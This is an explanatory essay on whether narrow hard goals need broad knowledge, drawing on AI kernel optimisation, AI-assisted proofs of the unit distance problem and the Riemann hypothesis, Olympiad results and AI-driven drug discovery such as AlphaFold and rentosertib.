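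### Speeding up one GPU kernel

A GPU is a chip that performs many calculations at once, and most AI systems run on GPUs. The online community GPUMode held a contest to write the fastest kernel, or GPU program, for TriMul, an operation at the core of AlphaFold. TriMul rescales its input, multiplies some numbers by others that act as adjustable gates, performs a large matrix multiplication, and then rescales and gates the result. Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave TTT-Discover a slow but correct kernel and asked for a faster one.

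The goal is narrow, and the winning idea is easy to explain. Much of the running time goes to moving numbers between the chip and its memory rather than to arithmetic. Suppose a program must apply a function to each number in one list and multiply the result by the matching number in a second list. With two separate kernels, the chip reads the first list, writes an intermediate list, reads it back, reads the second list and writes the answer, which is five transfers per number. A single "fused" kernel skips the intermediate list and needs only three. If it also stores numbers in 16 bits instead of 32, each transfer is half the size, and total traffic falls to 30% of the original.

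TTT-Discover's kernel fused the rescaling and gating steps, used 16-bit numbers, and used one of Nvidia's optimised libraries for the large multiplication. The kernel took 1,161 microseconds on Nvidia's H100 chip, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. On the older A100, it took 2,198 microseconds, less than half the best human entry's 4,531.

The evaluator ran every attempt on a real H100 and scored it by how long it took on a fixed set of input sizes. Attempts that gave wrong results scored zero. Nobody had to write down how the H100's memory behaves, because its effect on speed was included in the measured times. The evaluator also allowed enough numerical error to make 16-bit storage acceptable. People had chosen these settings with some idea of what the kernel was for.

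Pretraining supplied knowledge of the programming language and the usual tricks. The training text would have covered fusing operations, 16-bit numbers and the difficulty of beating the manufacturer's library. The contest's organisers reviewed the result and found its strategy similar to that of the best human entries but better executed. However, the knowledge from pretraining was far from enough. Without further training on the problem, the model's best solution in 25,600 independent attempts took 5,390 microseconds, slower than the fifth-best human entry at 4,233.

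While working on the problem, the system mostly learned which combinations of these tricks worked and how to write them correctly. Much of this knowledge was in the stored kernels, which later attempts could copy and improve, and some was in the updated model. The comparison with independent attempts can't show how much each contributed. Some of the lessons applied beyond the H100, since the same kernel also beat the best human entries on three other chips, including one from a different manufacturer, AMD, even though training used no timings from those chips.

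The method did less well in a second contest, for a kernel that the AI company DeepSeek uses in its language models. The contest used an AMD chip that wasn't available for training, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues timed the attempts on an Nvidia chip and hoped the results would carry over. None of the kernels was significantly faster than the best human entry. It is hard to say how much the difference in chips mattered, because the TriMul kernel had carried over well.

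The organisers also warned that the TriMul kernel's 16-bit storage, though within the contest's rules, might cause numerical problems in full-scale use. Yang, Yin and Wu (2026) argue more generally in *Discovery Foundation Models* that a search can't recover a property its evaluator doesn't measure. An engineer who knew how people would use the kernel might have noticed the risk and changed the test. Broader knowledge would have helped in deciding what to ask the system for, even though the system didn't need it to win the contest.

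### Wider or only deeper

Neither AlphaProof nor TTT-Discover seems to have become more broadly knowledgeable by working on one problem. Their designers added safeguards against losing knowledge, probably because intensive practice on one problem can damage skills the system still needs. While AlphaProof learns from variants of a theorem, a quarter of its training material still comes from Lean's general library and its earlier training. In its main training, the share was a tenth, all from the library. TTT-Discover's training penalizes moving too far from the original model.

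Attempts can also become too similar. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) compares short runs of training like TTT-Discover's with a version designed to preserve diversity. On Erdős's problem, an entropy measure of diversity was 0.67 bits near the end of the ordinary run and 1.62 bits in the other. The ordinary run still found a very slightly better solution.

In *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026), a study of programming tasks, performance peaked after one or two training steps and then fell as the model concentrated on too few kinds of answer. The study suggests that long training helps when good solutions are rare and partial scores give little guidance. But it used 320 attempts to TTT-Discover's 25,600 and lacked that system's methods for keeping the search varied, so the explanation remains a guess.

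Learning in all these systems mostly deepened their knowledge near the target. AlphaProof's variants widened that knowledge a little to neighbouring theorems, and TTT-Discover's stored solutions widened it a little to other ways of writing the same kernel. POET gained a wider range of skills, but only across obstacle courses, and it had no particular target. When a program can score every attempt, a single hard problem has therefore required only a varied search, which is a weaker condition than open-ended learning in POET's sense.

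The broad knowledge came from the pretrained models and from the people who set up the problems. Someone could test whether the models' broad knowledge was necessary by running TTT-Discover starting from two models with equal programming skill, one trained broadly and the other trained only on code and mathematics.

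## Theorem proving: what recent AI proofs drew on

An attempt at Erdős's problem about differences gets a score even if it breaks no record, but you usually can't tell how close half a proof is to working. In 2026 AI models settled two famous open problems that needed a proof, one in geometry and one about prime numbers. The range of mathematics in both solutions surprised mathematicians.

### Pairs of points at distance one

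Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2n, because each point has four neighbours and each pair uses two points.

A square grid has more pairs of points at unit distance if the unit is a suitable longer distance, such as √65 grid steps. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², two points are that far apart if they differ by 1 step along one axis and 8 along the other, or by 4 and 7. Each point away from the edge therefore has 16 neighbours at that distance, and a large grid of n points has about 8n such pairs.

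Erdős found such distances with the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Each one corresponds to a grid point, and its squared distance from zero is a² + b² = (a + bi)(a − bi). Some ordinary primes, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i), split into two Gaussian factors. Picking one factor from each pair and multiplying them gives different points at the same distance from zero. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i are both √65 from zero. Each new prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 adds another pair of factors and doubles the number of neighbours.

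However, each doubling lengthens the unit by a larger factor than the last. In a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 points, the primes 5, 13, 17 and 29 give a unit of about 179 steps and 64 neighbours. Including the next suitable prime, 37, would make the unit about 1,089 steps, longer than the side of the grid. The number of pairs therefore grows only like n^(1 + c/log log n) for some constant c, and the extra exponent shrinks to zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the extra exponent above a fixed positive value as n grows. The best upper bound, from 1984, is about n^(4/3), which is well above the growth he conjectured and so did not rule out a better arrangement.

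### Fixed primes and growing number systems

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found arrangements that disprove the conjecture. Erdős had kept one number system and used more and more primes. The new construction keeps the primes fixed and uses larger and larger number systems, so each doubling requires about the same proportional increase in the number of points.

A number field extends the ordinary fractions with the roots of some polynomial. Its degree is how many fractions it takes to specify one of its numbers. For example, the numbers a + bi, where a and b are fractions, form a field of degree 2. In a suitable field of degree 2f, one ordinary prime can split into f pairs of mirror-image factors, and picking one from each pair gives 2ᶠ combinations. These lead to many numbers of length 1, because a number divided by its mirror image always has length 1. For example, (2 + i)/(2 − i)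 = (3 + 4i)/5, which has length 1 because 3² + 4² = 5².

The field's counterparts of the whole numbers form a regular grid in 2f dimensions. The construction takes a slightly finer version of this grid, keeps the points inside a bounded region, and projects them onto a plane. Adding a number of length 1 to any point gives another point one unit away. In the type of field the model used, such a number has length 1 in each of the f planes that make up the larger space, so the second point rarely falls far outside the region.

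The number of points and the number of neighbours per point then both grow exponentially with f. Suppose increasing f by one multiplies the number of points by a million and doubles the number of neighbours each point has. Each of the n points then has about n^0.05 neighbours, since log 2 / log 1,000,000 ≈ 0.05, and this exponent doesn't shrink as n grows.

Two problems could spoil this. Factorisation in large number fields usually isn't unique, so some combinations of factors don't correspond to any number. The grid can also become too sparse. Both problems stay manageable in an infinite class field tower, an endless sequence of number fields, each containing the one before. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in the 1960s that such towers exist, and later number theorists learned how to make chosen primes split at every level. According to Alon and colleagues, the novelty was to let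 the degree of the number fields grow without limit in a problem about a flat plane.

The model's proof gave no value for the gain in the exponent. Alon and colleagues' simplified version gives about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) raised it to 0.014 by sharpening every step. Either figure refutes the conjecture, which allows only a gain that shrinks to zero as n grows. But nobody could see the improvement in a drawing, because, ignoring constant factors, n^0.014 reaches 2 only when n is about 3 × 10²¹.

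### Why experts had missed it

OpenAI (2026) describes the model as general-purpose, neither trained specifically for mathematics nor aimed at this problem. OpenAI tested it on a collection of Erdős problems. According to the model's written reasoning, the best arrangements can always have algebraic coordinates, possibly of enormous degree, and this degree might be a source of counterexamples and not just a nuisance. The reasoning continues, "Number fields deserve a closer look." The number theorist Arul Shankar found that most of the reasoning consisted of attempts to build a counterexample. The reasoning went quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics and became methodical once it reached the one that worked.

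Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, listed four conditions a human would have had to meet to make the discovery. A good mathematician would have had to spend significant time on the problem and make a serious effort to disprove a conjecture that Erdős repeatedly said he believed. They would also have had to think it worth extending the grid construction to other number fields, and know enough class field theory to see that existing results could complete the argument. If each condition held independently for one in ten of the people who knew the problem, only one in 10,000 would have met all four.

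Only the last condition is mainly about breadth of knowledge. Timothy Gowers, who had thought a little about the problem, was held back because he expected someone to prove the unit distance conjecture. He expected this because it would imply the distinct distances conjecture, which Guth and Katz had almost completely proved, although a false conjecture can also imply a true one.

Will Sawin described an obstacle that even an expert in number fields would have met. The natural first attempt is to replace the Gaussian integers with one other fixed field and let the region grow. Every choice of field gives exactly Erdős's bound again, so there is no sign that the choice matters. As with the 16-bit parity, a nearly correct approach looked no better than a completely wrong one.

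Jacob Tsimerman, another number theorist, had briefly tried to build a counterexample from number fields of bounded degree. He had also thought of letting the degree grow, but considered this "very scary" because such attempts often fail after a lot of work. Someone trying this has to choose the size of the primes, the size of the region and how much splitting to require, with little intuition about how the choices interact. He suggested that AI systems may have an advantage because they can explore such approaches for longer without being overwhelmed. Tsimerman evidently had most of the relevant knowledge, so more time would probably have helped him more than broader knowledge.

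Daniel Litt, who checked the proof for OpenAI, gave two possible reasons why a famous problem with a fairly short solution might stay open. People may have settled on the wrong belief or approach, or the solution may need ideas from an area that most of them don't know. He thought either explanation should make mathematicians uneasy about how much they specialise. He also pointed out that AI systems have had their best results by going through lists of problems and solving some of them, whereas a person picks a few questions and tries to understand them deeply.

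Melanie Matchett Wood believed that the experts who wrote about the proof would have found a counterexample if someone had brought them together to look for one. Nobody had a reason to do that before the model's proof. If she is right, people already had all the necessary knowledge, but it was spread among mathematicians who weren't working on the problem (Wood had never heard of it).

The model's advantage therefore came from both its broad mathematical knowledge and the effort it put into unlikely ideas. Understanding the finished proof takes much less knowledge than finding it did. Victor Wang notes that the proof takes only a few pages for a reader with one or two semesters of graduate algebraic number theory. One successful search is also a poor guide to how reliably this combination works because, as Wood warned, it doesn't show how often AI systems have claimed proofs that were wrong.

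### A first attempt at the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis seems to be a better test of whether hard problems require a lot of knowledge, because number theorists had worked on it intensively since 1859. The zeros of the Riemann zeta function determine how far the number of primes strays from a smooth estimate. The hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter lie on one vertical line in the complex plane, which keeps the deviation about as small as it could be. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the standard estimate of that number is off by at most about 1.1 million.

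In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an unsuccessful attempt to prove it. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of the company's Claude model to take "a real stab" at the problem. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner, whose messages were mostly encouragement, told it to try again. Claude then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which wrote hundreds of short programs, ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed each other's work.

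The second attempt proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the critical line, up from the previous bound of 41.6%, but it didn't prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude combined a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri with a recent series of papers that had made some techniques from 1973 usable without assuming the hypothesis. All of this work is on the zeta function or closely related to it, so the new result required connecting specialist papers rather than distant subjects.

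The search did use skills from outside number theory, such as programming and dividing up a large project. Other general knowledge may have been a hindrance. Anthropic suggests that Claude was sceptical at first because its training had covered how hard open problems are and how limited AI models are. Similarly, Gowers was confident that Erdős's conjecture was true. In both cases, knowing the problem's reputation discouraged a useful attempt.

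### Stepanov's method without derivatives

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and a generalised version covering a wider family of functions. They had worked on it from 6 October to 16 November, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). Alpöge had hoped since his student days to attempt the problem, and had tried to learn every tool that might be relevant.

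Their starting point was an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. It proves a version of the hypothesis for number systems built from polynomials, where the task is to count the solutions of an equation. Stepanov constructs a polynomial that has a zero repeated many times at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repetitions, so if each solution is a zero repeated ten times, there can be at most 100 solutions. Mathematicians usually use calculus to check for repeated zeros. For example, (x − 3)² and its derivative are both zero at x = 3, so the zero there counts twice.

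This doesn't carry over directly to ordinary whole numbers, because there is no obvious way to differentiate the number 12. In place of differentiation, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge uses a long chain of theta lifts, transformations that use theta functions to carry information from one highly symmetric family of functions to another. A simple theta function is 1 + 2q + 2q⁴ + 2q⁹ + …, whose exponents are the square numbers. Each lift takes the place of one more repetition of a zero.

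Claude proposed that the chain should have about √X lifts for a weighted count of the primes up to X, or 1,000 lifts for the primes up to a million. In his announcement, which the blog thezvi quotes at length, Alpöge says this is the step that would most astonish other mathematicians. He says that he chose the general direction and found a simpler setting to imitate, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. The Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compared Alpöge and Claude to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

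Alpöge wrote that the argument contains "an astounding amount of mathematics", far more than he had imagined as a student. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since explained its core in 15 steps. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, the steps connect the primes with theta functions and with elliptic curves that have complex multiplication, a kind of extra symmetry. For example, the curve y² = x³ − x has this symmetry because replacing x with −x and y with iy leaves the equation true.

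One of Rubinstein's central ideas is a conflict between divisibility and size. A nonzero whole number divisible by 2¹⁰ must be at least 1,024 in size, so any smaller multiple of 2¹⁰ must be zero. The proof builds far more complicated objects whose high divisibility conflicts with limits on their size, and this leads to the bound on the primes.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, about 17 million lines long. Two groups of Lean specialists confirmed the next day that it was correct. According to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, the original code had 175,188 files and took 21 hours to compile on a powerful machine. An analysis of its structure found that the final argument makes up only 6.6% of the code. Most of the rest builds the tools the argument needs, many of them well-developed theories that Lean's library had never included. A number theorist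 would simply cite these theories, so much of the length comes from spelling out existing knowledge.

Much of it was also unnecessary. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published a compact version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. They expanded all the definitions, looked for steps they could simplify across files, and then condensed everything again. Some parts needed new arguments, one of which removed a long section related to Vandiver's conjecture, another problem in number theory. As with complex analysis and the prime number theorem, some of the mathematics that Alpöge and Claude used to find a proof was not needed in every proof.

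Alpöge's announcement mentioned an unreadable written draft of more than 250,000 pages. Many reports repeated this, but Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he later said he had been joking. Rubinstein's account, which he wrote with help from three AI systems, had reached 265 pages and was still missing some intermediate proofs. AI systems did much of the work on two other expositions, which run to 1,687 and 1,155 pages. Neither has yet had a complete, independent review.

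Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a much shorter explanation on 2 December. Her six-page note constructs a weighted sum over certain primes and evaluates it only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on. She proves that if this sum never exceeds a certain limit, the Riemann hypothesis must be true, because a single zero off the critical line would push the sum above that limit. For the hardest part, proving that the sum stays within the limit, she relies on the Lean proof, including its use of theta lifts.

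Mathematicians therefore know that the theorem is true but don't yet understand very well why. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Terence Tao ranked the day's results by how well people had digested them and put this one last. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that the object of mathematics is to ask why, and that the released proof "doesn't answer it at all", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

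It also isn't clear whether the proof contains new theory. In March, Tao said a solution would probably take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that James Maynard of Oxford thought it was too early to tell how much of the proof was a conceptual breakthrough and how much was existing technique, though it seemed to use "an awful lot of mathematics". If most of it is existing technique, the main obstacle was combining more mathematics than any one person knows well, whereas new theory would mean that the search required more than knowing the existing literature.

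A different proof might need different knowledge. On the day of the announcement, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released a draft of more than 900 pages that he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. His former thesis adviser, Brian Conrad, said it took a completely different approach and had no major gaps, but Masullo said it was not fit for submission. If the proof holds up, Claude's range of techniques is not the only way to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

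### Mathematics and everything else

Both proofs drew on a broad range of knowledge, but almost all of it was mathematical. The unit-distance proof uses number fields, which geometers would consider a distant subject, and the Riemann proof uses several branches of number theory and geometry. Neither contains a fact about chemistry, history or people. The proofs support the idea that a distant fact can matter to a hard problem, but they don't show that it has to come from another science.

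These proofs also didn't test whether a hard goal forces an agent to acquire resources. Bostrom's imaginary AI turned the solar system into computers to settle the same hypothesis. Anthropic's staff supplied Claude with chips and electricity, and people decided when it should keep going, so Claude didn't have to know how to obtain any of these. The proof needed little enough computing power for a company to provide, but a project that ran out might have turned out differently.

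It is less clear whether the models needed their broad training, which covered far more than mathematics. Nobody has shown that an equally capable model trained only on mathematics would have failed. Some general training clearly helped, because mathematicians write papers in ordinary language and a model has to read them. In its August attempt, for example, Claude downloaded 54 papers to check that its result was new. But reading an English proof about primes takes much less general knowledge than translating an English novel.

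### Specialised and general systems at the Olympiad

Both specialised and general systems have attempted the International Mathematical Olympiad, which allows a partial comparison between them. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved two problems in algebra and one in number theory, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. People translated the problems into formal languages, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

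At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, an experimental OpenAI model and an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think each solved five problems and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contestants' time limit. The scores were a big advance, and the approach was also much more convenient, since no one had to build a separate system for geometry.

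However, these general models had also had a lot of practice at mathematics. Google said it trained Deep Think on data for multi-step reasoning and theorem proving, gave it a selection of good solutions to mathematical problems, and added general hints about Olympiad problems to its instructions. OpenAI's researchers credited general reinforcement learning methods and more computation, not techniques made for the contest, but they didn't publish the training data. A model described as "general-purpose" may therefore still have been trained specifically on mathematics.

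Specialised systems did about as well as the general models that year. Harmonic's Aristotle also solved five problems, with proofs in Lean. ByteDance's Seed-Prover, another Lean system, solved four during the contest and a fifth afterwards. All of these systems failed on the same combinatorics problem. The general models' lead over AlphaProof may therefore be due more to a year of progress, and perhaps to an easier set of problems, than to broad training.

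AlphaProof is the best evidence that contest problems need little knowledge from outside mathematics, because its own network learned from code and mathematical text. But Gemini helped it guess answers, and Aristotle also used a large language model that reasons informally, so neither system was completely narrow. We also can't infer from contest problems how a model trained only on mathematics would do on the Riemann hypothesis.

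### Elliptic curves with record ranks

On another problem in number theory, progress came mainly from more searching with a known technique. The curve y² = x³ − 2 contains the point (3, 5), since 25 = 27 − 2. The tangent line at that point meets the curve again where x = 129/100, and repeating constructions like this produces infinitely many more points whose coordinates are fractions. The rank of an elliptic curve is roughly the number of independent starting points needed to generate all such points. This curve has rank one, and nobody knows whether ranks can be arbitrarily large.

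Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun raised the record to at least 29 in 2024. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised it to at least 32 with a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). The technique starts with a family of curves, one for each value of a parameter, in which nearly every curve is guaranteed to have many independent points. A program then searches a huge number of parameter values for curves with even more. It can quickly discard most of them by counting the equation's solutions in remainder arithmetic for many small primes, because high-rank curves tend to have more solutions.

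This is closer to chess than to the unit distance problem. Searchers can measure their progress, since a curve of rank 30 is already a record on the way to 32, and more computing power lets them examine more curves. Elkies did draw on a distant subject, the geometry of certain surfaces, to find his families of curves. But later searchers could reuse his technique without repeating that work. So a problem may need broad knowledge for the first advance and much less for later records.

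### What the Riemann proof implies about other abilities

The proof restarted an old argument about whether success on a narrow problem is evidence of wider abilities. Hardly anyone had expected it so soon. Tao had suggested 2050 only 35 days earlier. Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Because the problem was chosen beforehand, the proof answers the worry that AI systems might have been solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for them.

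Yudkowsky argued that the methods behind the proof should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including the design of better AI. He compared the result to a company announcing that it had a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which isn't yet a weapon but was made by a process that could produce one. This is consistent with his 2021 remark that a system could prove the hypothesis well before the world was in danger. He is worried about what the same training could produce next, and that worry doesn't depend on the prover itself understanding people or institutions.

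Understanding AI raised the opposite possibility, that the kind of intelligence needed to solve the Riemann hypothesis might not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming. AI models could then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle with practical tasks such as planning a wedding.

The two views are closer than they seem, because Yudkowsky's claim covers only tasks with a definite test. Lean can check a proof in hours at little cost, and a model can learn from thousands of failures before anyone sees the result. A couple's wedding, by contrast, happens once, and the guests may not say what they thought of it. Many scientific goals fall between these cases because they have a definite test, but running it takes years and a lot of money.

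## Drug design: what specialised and general models have achieved

Developing a new drug is a narrow goal, and clinical trials test whether it has been met. Getting a drug approved usually takes seven steps, which require very different kinds of knowledge.

| Step | Knowledge it takes | Does a specialised model do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target, usually a protein that helps drive the disease | Disease biology, genetics, data from patients | Partly. Models rank candidates, but only trials in patients confirm the choice |
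| Finding the target's structure | Known protein shapes, and the sequences of related proteins | Yes, for most single proteins |
| Finding a molecule that binds to the target | The physics of binding, and measurements on similar molecules | Increasingly, though laboratories still have to check |
| Turning it into a usable drug | Chemical synthesis, solubility, how the liver breaks molecules down | Partly. Models suggest changes, and chemists make and test the results |
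| Checking for toxicity | Effects on every organ, in people of different ages and states of health | Only for some familiar kinds of harm |
| Designing and running trials | Medicine, statistics, ethics, what patients and hospitals will agree to | Models help to predict results, and people do most of the rest |
| Getting approval | Law, manufacturing, rival treatments, what regulators expect | No, though general-purpose models help to draft documents |

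### AlphaFold and the shapes of proteins

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but measuring the shape of one protein used to take months or years. In *Quo Vadis?*, a survey of AI in science, Jedlička (2026) treats AlphaFold, which predicts these shapes, as a prominent example of a specialised system and notes that earlier attempts to compute them had only limited success. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 won a contest to predict shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Its median score was about 92 out of 100, and biologists regard scores above about 90 as roughly as good as a measurement.

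Predicting protein structures was a bounded task because it had a large database and a clear score. Experimenters had put about 170,000 measured structures into a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, and anyone could score a prediction by comparing the positions of its atoms with the measured ones. At a commonly quoted $100,000 per structure, the measurements cost about $17 billion. AlphaFold needed these decades of laboratory work, whereas AlphaZero could generate its own practice games.

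The information AlphaFold used was also all about proteins. Related species have slightly different versions of the same protein. Suppose a positively charged amino acid at position 20 touches and attracts a negatively charged one at position 85. If a mutation makes position 20 negative, the fold may become unstable unless position 85 turns positive. The two positions therefore tend to change together across thousands of species, which suggests that they touch. AlphaFold's network learned to combine many such signs with patterns in the measured structures.

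AlphaFold's success at predicting protein structures is stronger evidence for bounded cognition than chess or Go. Biologists had worked on the problem for about 50 years, and its answers are facts about nature, so no rulebook supplies them. The training data included nothing about diseases, hospitals or money. AlphaFold's builders needed knowledge that wasn't in that data, including enough geometry and machine learning to design a network suited to molecules.

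Later models predict the next step, binding. AlphaFold 3 (2024) predicts how a protein fits together with other molecules, including possible drugs. In a test on several hundred structures, it placed about 76% of the small molecules within two ångströms (roughly the width of an atom) of their measured positions. Boltz-2, which researchers at MIT and the company Recursion released in 2025, also estimates how tightly a molecule binds. But Matthew Masters and colleagues found in 2025 that models of this kind often put a molecule in its usual pocket even after the team had altered the pocket so that the molecule should no longer bind there. As with the network trained on taxi routes, good results on familiar cases can hide an incoherent model. This matters for drug design because a new drug is often an unfamiliar case.

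### Where drug candidates fail

The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade group, calculated success rates for drug programmes from 2011 to 2020. About 52% got through Phase 1, which mainly tests safety in a small number of people. Of those, 29% got through Phase 2, which looks for signs that the drug works in patients. About 58% of the programmes that reached Phase 3, a larger trial meant to confirm the benefit, got through it, and regulators approved 91% of the applications that followed. Multiplying these rates gives 7.9%, or about one approval for every 13 programmes that enter trials.

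If a better design tool raised the Phase 1 success rate from 52% to 90% and changed nothing else, the overall success rate would still be only about 14%. There are early signs of this pattern. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed Phase 1 by the end of 2023, of which 21 had succeeded. In Phase 2, 4 of 10 had succeeded, but 10 molecules are too few to tell whether AI has improved on the usual 29%.

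Phase 2 trials are so hard to pass because most failures have little to do with how well the molecule fits its target. Duxin Sun and colleagues estimated in 2022 that, of the drugs that fail in trials, 40–50% fail because they don't work well enough, about 30% because they are too toxic, and only 10–15% because they have poor drug-like properties, such as low solubility.

Merck's Alzheimer's drug verubecestat was designed to block an enzyme that helps produce amyloid, the protein that builds up in patients' brains. It did block the enzyme, and it cut the amount of amyloid in patients' spinal fluid by more than 60%, but it did not slow the disease in a trial of almost 2,000 people. A perfect prediction of how the molecule binds would not have helped, because the mistake was about what drives the disease or when treatment has to start.

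A drug's safety can also depend on facts far removed from its purpose. Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib raised "good" cholesterol by about 70% in a trial of some 15,000 people, but more people died while taking it than in the comparison group. It also raised blood pressure, apparently through an effect on the adrenal glands unrelated to its intended target. Such effects could in principle be predicted from the structure of the drug and of everything it meets in the body, but nobody has a complete list of what it meets or knows how that varies between patients.

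Knowledge from another field can improve a drug programme's chance of success. Eric Minikel and colleagues found in 2024 that programmes were 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetic studies linked the drug's target to the disease. Drug development is therefore better evidence than theorem proving that hard tasks need broad knowledge. But the missing facts in these examples are all about biology and medicine, which together are much broader than chemistry but still a small part of general knowledge about the world.

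### Finding rentosertib's target and molecule

Rentosertib is an experimental drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue gradually fills the lungs. Without treatment, patients typically live two to three years. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's target and to design the molecule.

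The company's target-finding software, PandaOmics, combined molecular measurements of patients' tissue with maps of how genes and proteins interact. It also used text from papers, grant applications and clinical trial records. Several methods each produced a ranked list of genes. The developers had checked the approach by training models on data from before a certain date and testing whether they predicted which targets drug companies turned to later. This is a reasonable test, but it measures the industry's interest in a target rather than whether the target led to an effective drug.

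Ren and colleagues then narrowed the list to kinases, which are enzymes that switch other proteins on or off, and certain related receptors. They also required that the target be new for this disease and that a small molecule could block it. A kinase called TNIK ranked first. Ren and colleagues cite earlier research connecting TNIK with several signalling pathways that drive scarring, so Zuojun Xu, who leads the Phase 3 trial, went too far in saying in an announcement by Insilico Medicine (2026) that TNIK had never been linked to fibrosis. The software picked out a target that nobody had followed up in this disease, partly because people had set it to favour new ones.

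A second program, Chemistry42, designed the molecule. Other researchers had already measured the structure of the relevant part of TNIK, so Chemistry42 did not need AlphaFold. Ren and colleagues targeted the pocket where TNIK binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. They specified one point where the drug should form a hydrogen bond, and favoured molecules with a water-repelling part to fill a deeper cavity. That cavity differs more from one kinase to another, so a drug that fills it should affect fewer other kinases. Thirty generative models then proposed molecules in parallel and shared their scores.

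The first molecules that bound tightly to TNIK would have made poor drugs. They broke down quickly in liver preparations, interfered with enzymes that process other medicines, and hardly dissolved. Further rounds of design and testing dealt with these problems and led to rentosertib. It took about 18 months to get from choosing a target to nominating a candidate drug. Contract laboratories in several countries tested the drug on cells, mice and rats. Seventy-eight healthy volunteers took part in a Phase 1 trial in New Zealand.

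### Rentosertib in patients

*AI Meets IPF*, an account by the company's own researchers, describes the Phase 2a trial, which took place at 22 sites in China and ended in August 2024. It lasted 12 weeks for each of its 71 patients. Three groups of 18 took 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day, and 17 patients took a placebo. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking what. About half of the patients were also taking nintedanib or pirfenidone, the two standard drugs.

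The trial measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group taking 60 mg once a day (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 in the placebo group (−116.1 to 75.6). The difference is about 119 millilitres, but a rough calculation from the two intervals gives a range of about −10 to 250. This was also the best result of three dosing schedules, which makes a chance difference more likely. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* describes the quality-of-life results as "largely inconclusive". *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium among the rare side effects.

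In *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment* (Saintsing, 2025), the pharmacologist Simon Cruwys, who was not involved in the trial, was cautiously optimistic about TNIK but worried that rentosertib brought no extra benefit to patients already on a standard drug. The company's researchers report a similar trend in patients with and without such drugs, but each of these subgroups had only about nine patients, too few to show whether rentosertib adds a benefit to standard treatment.

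Cruwys also pointed out that Insilico had used the same kinds of data and animal tests as everyone else, and said that this approach had produced no new treatment for the disease in 14 years. US regulators did approve one, nerandomilast, in October 2025, but most other candidates have failed in later trials. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that bexotegrast, for example, reduced the loss of lung function in a 12-week trial much like rentosertib's. But its developer, Pliant Therapeutics, stopped a larger trial in 2025 because of safety concerns.

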